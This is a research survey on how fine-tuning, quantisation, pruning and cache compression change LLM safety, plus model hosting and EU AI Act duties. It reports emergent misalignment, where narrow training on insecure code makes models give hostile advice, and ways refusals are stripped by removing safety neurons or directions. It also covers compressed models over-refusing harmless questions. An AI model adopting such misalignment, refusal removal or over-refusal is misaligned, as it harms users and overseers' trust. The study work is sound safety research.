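Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that most safety studies choose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner would choose the settings that work best on the task. They trained LoRA adapters on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, mostly on tasks with checkable answers: school maths, science questions, and true-or-false reading questions. After each of five epochs, they measured task accuracy and evaluated the models' answers to 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources.

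The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving, so the most accurate version is usually one of the later, safer ones. By the last epoch, the two models with 8 billion weights gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which had started at 27%, gave fewer, and only Llama-3.2-1B gave more on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

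Some of the apparent harm came from errors by the judge, Llama Guard 3. One of the science datasets, ARC, trains a model to reply with a single letter. Models that had overfitted to it also replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" contains nothing harmful. The version of Qwen3-8B that was most accurate on ARC appeared to give harmful answers to 35.8% of the prompts, up from 6.8% before training. This model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the judge's training data probably contained no answers like the ones it gave.

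Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers as well as their safety, because the misjudged answers looked least like normal text. Reading a sample of the answers would also catch the problem.

Seemingly minor choices, such as the prompt set and the judge, changed other conclusions too. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its base model on one set of prompts and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked only whether the model complied, gave higher rates than Llama Guard because a model can answer a worrying question harmlessly. For the smallest model, the two judges sometimes disagreed about whether training had made it better or worse.

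### Where the two studies agree

Taraghi and colleagues compared methods using one set of prompts and fixed settings, whether or not those settings suited each method. The Canadian team tested only LoRA, but followed it through training, chose versions by accuracy, and varied the prompts and the judge. Their results on LoRA are compatible. Fine-tuning with LoRA on harmless data did not usually cause refusals to collapse in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the same procedure helped some base models and harmed others.

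The ranking of the methods comes only from Taraghi and colleagues. When they had GPT-4.1 label 19,800 answers of the same kind, it agreed with Llama Guard 2 on 86% to 93% of them and put the methods in the same order. They had also removed the models with the worst conversations, which makes the one-letter problem less likely. They did not filter the coding models this way, so some of the fall in safety there could be a fall in coherence.

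The pattern over epochs comes only from the Canadian study. Taraghi and colleagues compared one epoch with five and found no consistent difference in safety.

Guo and colleagues found that Llama gave 44.8% unsafe answers after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which is hard to reconcile with either. The training data may explain part of it. Every Alpaca example shows the model doing what a user asks, which is closer to answering a harmful request than solving a maths problem is. But Taraghi and colleagues also trained on general conversations, and Llama stayed stable. They used much smaller adapters, usually at a lower learning rate, so their result may not hold for a company that trains a larger adapter on general instructions.

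### Adding refusals with a small adapter

Developers can also use LoRA to make a model refuse more. Safety training with full fine-tuning tends to make reasoning models worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in maths, science and code close to the original, and rank 1 was enough to achieve this. Adapting a single feed-forward matrix in each of the middle 16 layers worked about as well on maths and science as adapting all 48 layers, and slightly less well on code.

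Their explanation is that refusing is a simple change and reasoning is a complicated ability. Full fine-tuning changed each matrix in dozens of directions, most of which refusals did not need. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the damage to the original ability is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{task}}}{d_{\text{base}}}$$

Here C is the loss of a model that has completely forgotten the original task, r is the adapter's rank, r_task is the rank the new task needs, and d_base measures how many directions the original ability is spread over. If the new task is refusal and needs rank 1, and the adapter has rank 4, an ability spread over 100 directions loses at most 3% of C, while one spread over 10 could lose up to 30%.

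This predicts that LoRA should work less well on models whose abilities are simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. But Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, had good results with three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so the Qwen2 model's small size may have been the problem. Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, paired with safe responses. They also trained some of the fully fine-tuned models on 12,000 general examples, meant to preserve the models' abilities.

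| Model and training | Harmful answers to new jailbreaks | MMLU | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
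| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

Llama's 9.3% on MMLU is far below what guessing would give. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions. LoRA avoided this on the tests in the table, but none of them includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. An over-cautious model is most likely to refuse questions of this kind. LoRA lowered MMLU accuracy more on Mistral-7B, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

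### Constraining the adapter

SafeLoRA instead limits what an ordinary adapter can change. It treats the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training as the directions that matter for safety. After LoRA training, it checks how closely each matrix's update matches those directions, and replaces poorly matched updates with their projections onto them. This needs no extra data or training, but discards part of what the adapter learned.

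The Canadian team measured how much that costs. Each cell below gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
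| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA halved Llama's harmful answers after fine-tuning on maths, with almost no loss in task performance, and improved both safety and task performance for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-8B on science it made both worse, even in the version chosen for being safest. Many of the differences in harm are only a few points, which is less than a change of judge or prompts can produce. SafeLoRA takes little compute to try, but results on one model and task don't reliably predict results on another.

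### Narrow training with broad effects

The fine-tuning data discussed so far was harmless or taught refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving hostile or dangerous advice. This behavior, which they call emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

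Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples using a variant of LoRA at different ranks. Smaller adapters produced more misaligned answers, with 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with about 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Rank-32 adapters trained on safe code instead gave about 0.1%, so learning a narrow task was not enough to cause the misalignment.

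They suggest that models already contain something like a villainous character that writes insecure code. A tiny adapter has too little capacity to learn the flaws as a separate skill, so strengthening that character is the easiest way to fit the data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports similar findings from several studies, in which a single direction inside the model, or a single LoRA direction, accounts for the misbehaviour.

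The effect of rank is less general than the explanation. Drake and Eberstadt trained one model per rank, and the peak at low ranks did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. At rank 32, one of five repeated runs on the 32-billion-parameter model showed no effect. Rank may also matter only because larger adapters learned the task better. Fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models still gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the training data was openly harmful, in this case bad medical advice.

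A small adapter can thus preserve refusals after training on harmless data and still spread bad behaviour after training on flawed data. This risk matters to well-meaning companies because flawed code or poor advice can get into a dataset unnoticed. The misbehaviour is also easy to miss in testing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring it out far more than others, and they could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

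One preventive method is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. The model can then produce the flawed code in response to the instruction, without its behaviour changing more broadly. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. The method works only if someone already knows what is wrong with the data.

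## Safety, fairness and privacy after compression

Pruning or quantising a model adds no training data, so it can't teach the model unwanted behaviour the way flawed fine-tuning data can. But it changes or removes a large share of the weights, and a model's refusals depend on its weights as much as its ability to do arithmetic does. Junyuan Hong and colleagues examined quantised and pruned models in an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). Later researchers have asked whether a compressed model that keeps its accuracy also behaves as it did before.

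### Does behaviour follow ability?

Von Rad and colleagues tested their compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 30 datasets, following TrustLLM, a set of trust tests. Each score in the first six columns is a percentage of the original model's score. The last column gives the share of plainly harmful requests that the model refused. The original Llama refused 87% and the original Qwen 91%.

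| Version | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Ethics | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, scattered zeros | 89 | 101 | 85 | 84 | 95 | 89 | 78% |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 56 | 96 | 94 | 73 | 87 | 72 | 60% |
| Llama, AWQ, 4 bits | 91 | 98 | 68 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 87% |
| Llama, GPTQ, 4 bits | 93 | 84 | 77 | 97 | 92 | 99 | 89% |
| Llama, narrower Minitron | 54 | 84 | 75 | 79 | 70 | 86 | 36% |
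| Qwen, Wanda, scattered zeros | 94 | 77 | 58 | 97 | 108 | 98 | 86% |
| Qwen, AWQ, 4 bits | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 | 102 | 100 | 89% |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4 bits | 94 | 87 | 72 | 103 | 94 | 100 | 88% |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 96 | 72 | 124 | 102 | 95 | 95 | 81% |

Von Rad and colleagues ranked all 17 combinations of method and model by how much ability they kept, and compared these ranks with their ranks on each dimension. The rank correlations were between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, but −0.04 for safety, 0.36 for fairness and 0.33 for privacy. They conclude that good performance is no evidence of safe, fair or private behaviour, and that these have to be tested directly.

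That advice is sensible, but the scores support it less than the correlations suggest. The safety score averages three tests: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The rank correlation between ability and the first test alone is about 0.83. Models that lost more ability refused fewer harmful requests, and the Minitrons, which lack instruction tuning, refused only 36%. This pattern is less visible in the average because models that refuse less also do better on the harmless questions.

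The jailbreak scores are unreliable. The AI judge agreed with human raters on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers. Also, 13 of the 19 published jailbreak scores match, to two decimal places, scores for refusing harmful requests, usually for a different version of the model. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests a copying error. GPTQ's poor safety scores come almost entirely from the jailbreak test, as does most of Qwen's apparent weakness on safety.

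The fairness and privacy scores have problems too. Part of the fairness score comes from a test of income predictions for different groups, and results on this test vary widely. AWQ lowered Llama's score on the test from 70 to 6 but hardly changed its scores on stereotypes and preferences. The privacy score averages how often a model refuses to give out email addresses with how often it discloses them, so a model that leaks more addresses gets a higher score.

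Seventeen pairs are too few to show that ability and behaviour are unrelated, even with perfect scores. A rank correlation from 17 pairs has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and an observed value of 0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.72. The pairs also come from only two base models, one Qwen and one Llama. Qwen lost less on most dimensions, but many differences between the two models could explain this.

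### Refusals at different bit-widths

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test of 1,067 open-ended questions. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge rated safe. The judge agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
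| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a method's safety ranking on one model may not hold for another. Five language experts rated some of the Llama answers and judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% for the 2-bit QUIP# version. The QUIP# version also gave gibberish or repetitive answers 6.3% of the time.

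Multiple-choice safety tests can miss such changes. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Only 63.3% of its open-ended answers were safe, but it scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original model.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed models that pass a quality check but fail a safety check. The tests covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. The table counts the versions that lost at most 2 points of quality but whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Formats whose names start with Q are GGUF formats, which are popular for running models on personal computers.

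| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q5_K_M (5 bits) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S (3 bits) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. By a direct count, its refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while Mistral-7B's fell by 16 and 12. This fits the pattern that compression harms small models most.

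It is harder to explain why AWQ and GPTQ did so much worse than a GGUF format with about the same number of bits. Kadadekar combined earlier GGUF evaluations with newer ones of AWQ and GPTQ, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. His quality measures are also weak, since two of the three mainly measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Llama-3.2-1B gained 8 points on one of these after 4-bit rounding, which is implausible as a real improvement. A maths test might have flagged some of these models. Still, the results show that a model can pass a common kind of quality check after losing most of its refusals.

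*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often quantised versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests. The original, unquantised model complied 0.3% of the time.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

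Compliance rose as the number of bits fell, most steeply below 4 bits. But every method except AWQ also trained the model on ordinary conversations, so these figures mix the effects of rounding and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably explains why QLoRA's compliance rate is so high even at 8 bits. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues compare a 42.4% compliance rate for 4-bit AWQ with the original model's 0.3%. They measured the 42.4% with altered sampling settings, which alone raised the original's rate to 25.1%, so rounding added about 17 points rather than 42.

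### Quantising the cache

Engineers can also quantise the key-value cache without quantising the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured how often the compressed version answered harmful requests that the original had refused.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at 6 bits, but its perplexity rose 1,803-fold, so any ordinary check would have caught the problem. The most practically relevant result comes from the serving program vLLM, where one standard 8-bit cache format removed 30.3% of Qwen's refusals and a more precise one removed 7.1%.

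### Low-rank factorised models

Asante and colleagues factorised LLaMA-2 13B with three methods and found both gains and losses. The compressed models reproduced fewer email addresses from a well-known collection of company emails that often appears in training data. They leaked between 0.002% and 0.79%, compared with 1.91% for the original model elsewhere in the study. The published comparison gives 3.99% for the original, but that row matches a version fine-tuned on maths, so the improvement is smaller than it appears there. Leakage plausibly fell because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store exact text.

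The compressed models were worse at protecting personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. When simply asked for these details, the original model disclosed them 5.7% of the time and the compressed models 26% to 57% of the time. When the prompt first showed examples of refusing, the rates were 3.3% for the original and 13% to 29% for the compressed models. Accuracy on moral judgements fell by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples. Income predictions became less fair between groups with two of the compression methods, but fairness stayed close to the original with the third, BASEL.

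Asante and colleagues also report better robustness, measured by how much accuracy falls when someone rewords the input to mislead the model. On one test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the original model lost 37.5 points and the half-compressed versions lost 10 to 14. But a model that does worse on the normal questions has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller fall may not mean it is harder to mislead. On two other tests, some compressed versions lost more than the original.

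### Compressed models and small models trained from scratch

Instead of compressing a larger model, someone whose device has little memory could use a model that was small from the start. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared the two options on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. A 4-bit Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights averaged about 63%, close to the 16-bit original's 65%. Four 16-bit models with 360 to 500 million weights, which take up roughly as much memory as the 4-bit model, averaged 45% to 52%.

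The averages depend on an odd fairness score. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 72% on fairness and the 7-billion-weight version only 28%, so the smaller model ranked as more trustworthy overall. Without fairness, the 4-bit GPTQ model averages 62% and the small models 45% to 53%, so the main conclusion holds. However, the smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, scored higher than the quantised model on privacy (49% against 40%). The benchmark also doesn't test whether models refuse harmful requests.

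Lin and colleagues found little change after rounding weights to 4 or 3 bits in models with at least 1.5 billion weights, but clear losses after pruning. They also distilled a 7-billion-weight Qwen model into a 3-billion-weight one, which raised the smaller model's average score from 54.9% to 56.5%. This is weak evidence that distillation helps, because the gain is small and the student scored higher than its teacher.

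### Explanations for the losses

One explanation is that the calibration text contains no harmful requests, so the compression program doesn't identify which weights matter for refusing them. Von Rad and colleagues showed that reasoning text helps pruned models reason, but did not try safety text. In a related test by Chen and colleagues, AQLM adjusted Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples. The model complied with 18.5% of harmful requests when the examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful. The choice of text therefore matters a great deal when a method also trains the model, but the test doesn't show that a lack of safety examples causes the losses in methods like AWQ and Wanda, which use the text only to measure activations.

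Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model, which compression can easily damage. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, removing a few safety-critical neurons, or one direction in the model's activations, can substantially weaken refusals. Asante and colleagues apply this idea to factorisation. If v is the vector that makes a model refuse, and λₖ is its component along the k-th direction of a weight matrix, keeping only the strongest r′ of r directions leaves an error of

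$$\|v-\hat v\|^2 = \sum_{k=r'+1}^{r}\lambda_k^2$$

Discarding more directions can remove more of the refusal vector. This argument is theoretical, and the paper's own results fit it poorly. The experiments used a base model without safety training, which refused only 2.4% of direct requests for personal details before compression, so lost refusals can't account for most of the extra leakage.

Kadadekar tested the idea on 17 versions of his models, including the uncompressed ones. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But this was true of both safe and unsafe versions, so it did not predict which ones would stop refusing. The refusal direction also barely moved, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every quantised model. He cites similar findings from *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal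 in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). A model can apparently stop refusing even when its refusal direction is preserved.

The evidence is better for the cache. Xu and colleagues argue that refusals use a few weak directions, while perplexity reflects all of them. If those directions carry a hundredth of the average energy, the same rounding noise is a hundred times larger relative to them. They also blame outliers that share a scale with the refusal channels (entries). To test this, they rounded the most sensitive layer's cache twice, once with a single scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and calculated

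$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with one scale}}$$

Separate scales prevented 77% of the losses in Mistral-7B. A low percentage means that the refusal channels are themselves outliers, so finer scales won't help. Combined with a count of the sensitive layers, this percentage predicted which repair would work on all nine main models and on one from another family. These predictions are stronger support than a correlation found afterwards.

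Some score changes probably reflect weaker ability rather than a change in values. In UniComp, Llama pruned with the 2:4 pattern chose between social groups less often when told to pick one, which von Rad and colleagues attribute to its failure to follow instructions. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the same kind of pruning doubled Llama's fairness score from 36% to 72%, while its ethics score fell from 81% to 60%. Xu and colleagues found clearer evidence in Yi-9B with a 2-bit cache, which could no longer tell harmless requests from harmful ones. It refused 85% of harmless requests, up from 2%, and answered 55% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. No one seems to have measured how much of the general decline weaker ability explains.

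### Repairs that researchers have measured

Q-resafe restores a quantised model's safety with further training. The original and the quantised model both answer a set of prompts, and the training teaches the quantised one to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights that an importance score marks as critical for safety. On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat made with QLoRA, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from about 42% to 2.4% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Ordinary preference training on all the weights also reached 2.4%, but took 3.8 GPU-hours. At 2 bits, the model still complied with 12.4% of harmful requests after Q-resafe.

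Repairing the model by updating only the top 20% of weights left compliance at 13.9%. It took updating 60% to reach 1.8%, close to the 1.6% from updating all of them. This is some evidence against the idea that refusals depend on a tiny part of the model. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the critical weights at 16 bits. With altered sampling settings, compliance was 30.6%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary AWQ and 29.8% for the original model.

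Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the cache's most sensitive layers at 16 bits, using a separate scale for every 64 channels, or both, depending on the model. Finding the right option takes about 35 minutes on one GPU and requires no training. The chosen option recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and added less than 1% to latency.

Pruning can preserve or improve a model's safety, depending on which weights it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that detects adversarial prompts and responds by preserving the parts of the model involved in refusal. Its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of an ordinary pruning method using the same amount of computation. The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead removes weights linked to unsafe answers, which raised refusals on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

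Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to prevent the damage by gradually removing the safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to refuse without them. This spreads the refusal behaviour over more of the network. Across four models, the method cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. They designed it to resist people who deliberately remove safety neurons, so it is a promising but indirect way to prevent accidental damage from ordinary compression.

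## What changes when an adapted or compressed model is deployed

The researchers who made these measurements could compare the original model with the altered one, but most users have only the altered one. One organisation trains a model, another may fine-tune it, a third may round its weights and a fourth may run it on its servers. Even if each tests its own version carefully, the version that answers users' questions may go untested.

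### From the developer's tests to the user's answer

If an insurance company builds an assistant for its claims department from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), some earlier test results stop applying at each step.

| Step | What may change | What earlier tests don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the base model | Nothing yet | The company's own tasks and documents |
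| The company trains an adapter | A small set of added parameters | Refusals, fairness and general ability after the training |
| Someone merges the adapter and rounds the weights | Nearly every weight | Damage from rounding, including to the new skill |
| A host serves the result | Precision, cache format, context length, filters, default settings | Whatever the host changed |

OpenAI and Moonshot AI test some models at the precision in which they release them, which narrows the gap between the model tested and the model deployed. The gap widens again as soon as someone fine-tunes such a model or converts it to another format.

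The company's own engineers are most likely to make a mistake at the third step. If they evaluate the adapter on a 16-bit base model but ship a merged 4-bit file, they haven't evaluated the model that customers will use. Checking only the quality of the 4-bit file isn't enough either, because some small models pass quality checks even after they stop refusing most of the requests they used to refuse.

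### What model hubs record

The company often can't use public records on Hugging Face to trace a download back to a version that someone tested. *TensorDex* (2026), which describes a storage system for model files, counted 2,751,212 model repositories in March 2026 and found no record of the model's family in 74.2% of them. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked one. Some of these are presumably original models with no parent to name, so the figures somewhat overstate how often records are missing.

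Even when a model's repository names its base model, the name may be wrong. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which infers a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, the field naming the base model is optional and nobody verifies it. Users also copy these fields from other repositories. In September 2024, Reflection-70B attracted attention as a breakthrough fine-tune until volunteers compared weights and found that the claims about it did not hold up.

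Documentation is also often missing or short. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page that describes a model's use, performance and risks. The median card had 238 words, which leaves little room for test results. *Learning From the Best* (2026) recommends that a quantised model's card state the method, the source model and the expected loss of quality, and suggests that hubs automatically check for missing sections.

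Researchers can often recover a model's ancestry without any of this. At least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 describe traces in the weights that survive fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantisation. But knowing a model's ancestry doesn't tell them what anyone tested. Weights from untrusted sources can also behave differently once someone compresses them or combines them with others, so testing the file as downloaded is not enough.

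### One model name, many services

A company that doesn't want to run its own GPUs can pay a host to serve an open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such hosts in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts sampled, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Hosts mostly priced popular models close to the developer's own price, but speed and context length varied widely. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of over a million requests, while others responded slowly to nearly 5% of a smaller number.

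A shorter context limit matters most to a company with long documents, because a contract that fits on one host may not fit on another. Some hosts also answered failed requests with an empty reply marked as a success, which an automated system could easily mistake for a real answer. Performance also changed over time, so a single comparison of hosts soon becomes out of date.

In a comparison by Li, He and colleagues, sending each request for Qwen3-32B to a suitable host cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the official price of 7,355 yuan. But they work for a company that sells this kind of routing, and they did not test whether the cheaper answers were equally good. They warn that a host may quantise or fine-tune a model, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or change default settings without the customer seeing it.

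*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosts, lists several reasons a hosted model can behave differently from the original even when an honest host uses exactly the claimed weights. The host may use different software, split text into tokens differently, or group requests in ways that slightly change the arithmetic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that hosts also have a motive to substitute a smaller or quantised version, because large models are expensive to serve and hosts are under pressure to answer quickly.

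Customers can test for model substitution using only the text of a service's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how typical each answer is of the claimed model, adjusts the whole batch once for differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

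Lower precision is harder to spot, because the model is nominally the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that how well a test could tell a 4-bit version from the 16-bit one depended on the model and the test prompts. With the best prompts, the difference was easier to detect in larger models, and the test did not flag a difference between two separate 16-bit runs. A contract that fixes the precision of both the weights and the cache is a simpler safeguard, and these audits can help enforce it.

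### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one professionally. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the law treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

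A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this only to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

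As far as public records show, the criterion still stands in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the list of changes in *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, does not include the criterion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

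The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

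### Why LoRA and rounding fall far below one third

Training every weight takes three multiply-adds, or six separate operations, per weight for each token, so total compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose the insurance company trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each in three passes, for a total of 75 million tokens. Full fine-tuning would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and LoRA would take about two-thirds of that. Rounding the weights takes even less. GPTQ needed about 10 minutes for this model, and the table's estimate generously assumes that the GPU performed 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout.

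| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% |
| LoRA on 75 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.001% |
| NVIDIA's pruning and distillation | 9 × 10²¹ | 4% |

The company would have to train its adapter on about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Even under the fixed fallback of a third of 10²³, its training run would be about 14,000 times too small. NVIDIA's Minitron figure, which covers the training of one pruned model, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's own fine-tuning, is also far below a third.

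According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the criterion. Anyone whose modification meets it has to document only their own changes and the data they used. If the original developer quantizes a model, the result does not count as a new model, because the guidelines treat everything the developer does after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Other routes to responsibility

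A company that falls below the threshold still has some duties. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes six ways in which a deployer can become a provider of a model or a system. One is a change of purpose. If a personnel department screens a few job applicants with a general chatbot, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. The same would happen to the insurance company if its assistant helped decide who gets life or health insurance. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027.

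Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should also count as its provider, but could avoid this by choosing an invented name. They read the Act by analogy here, and their reading is not settled law. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and may have to pay for harm that defects cause.

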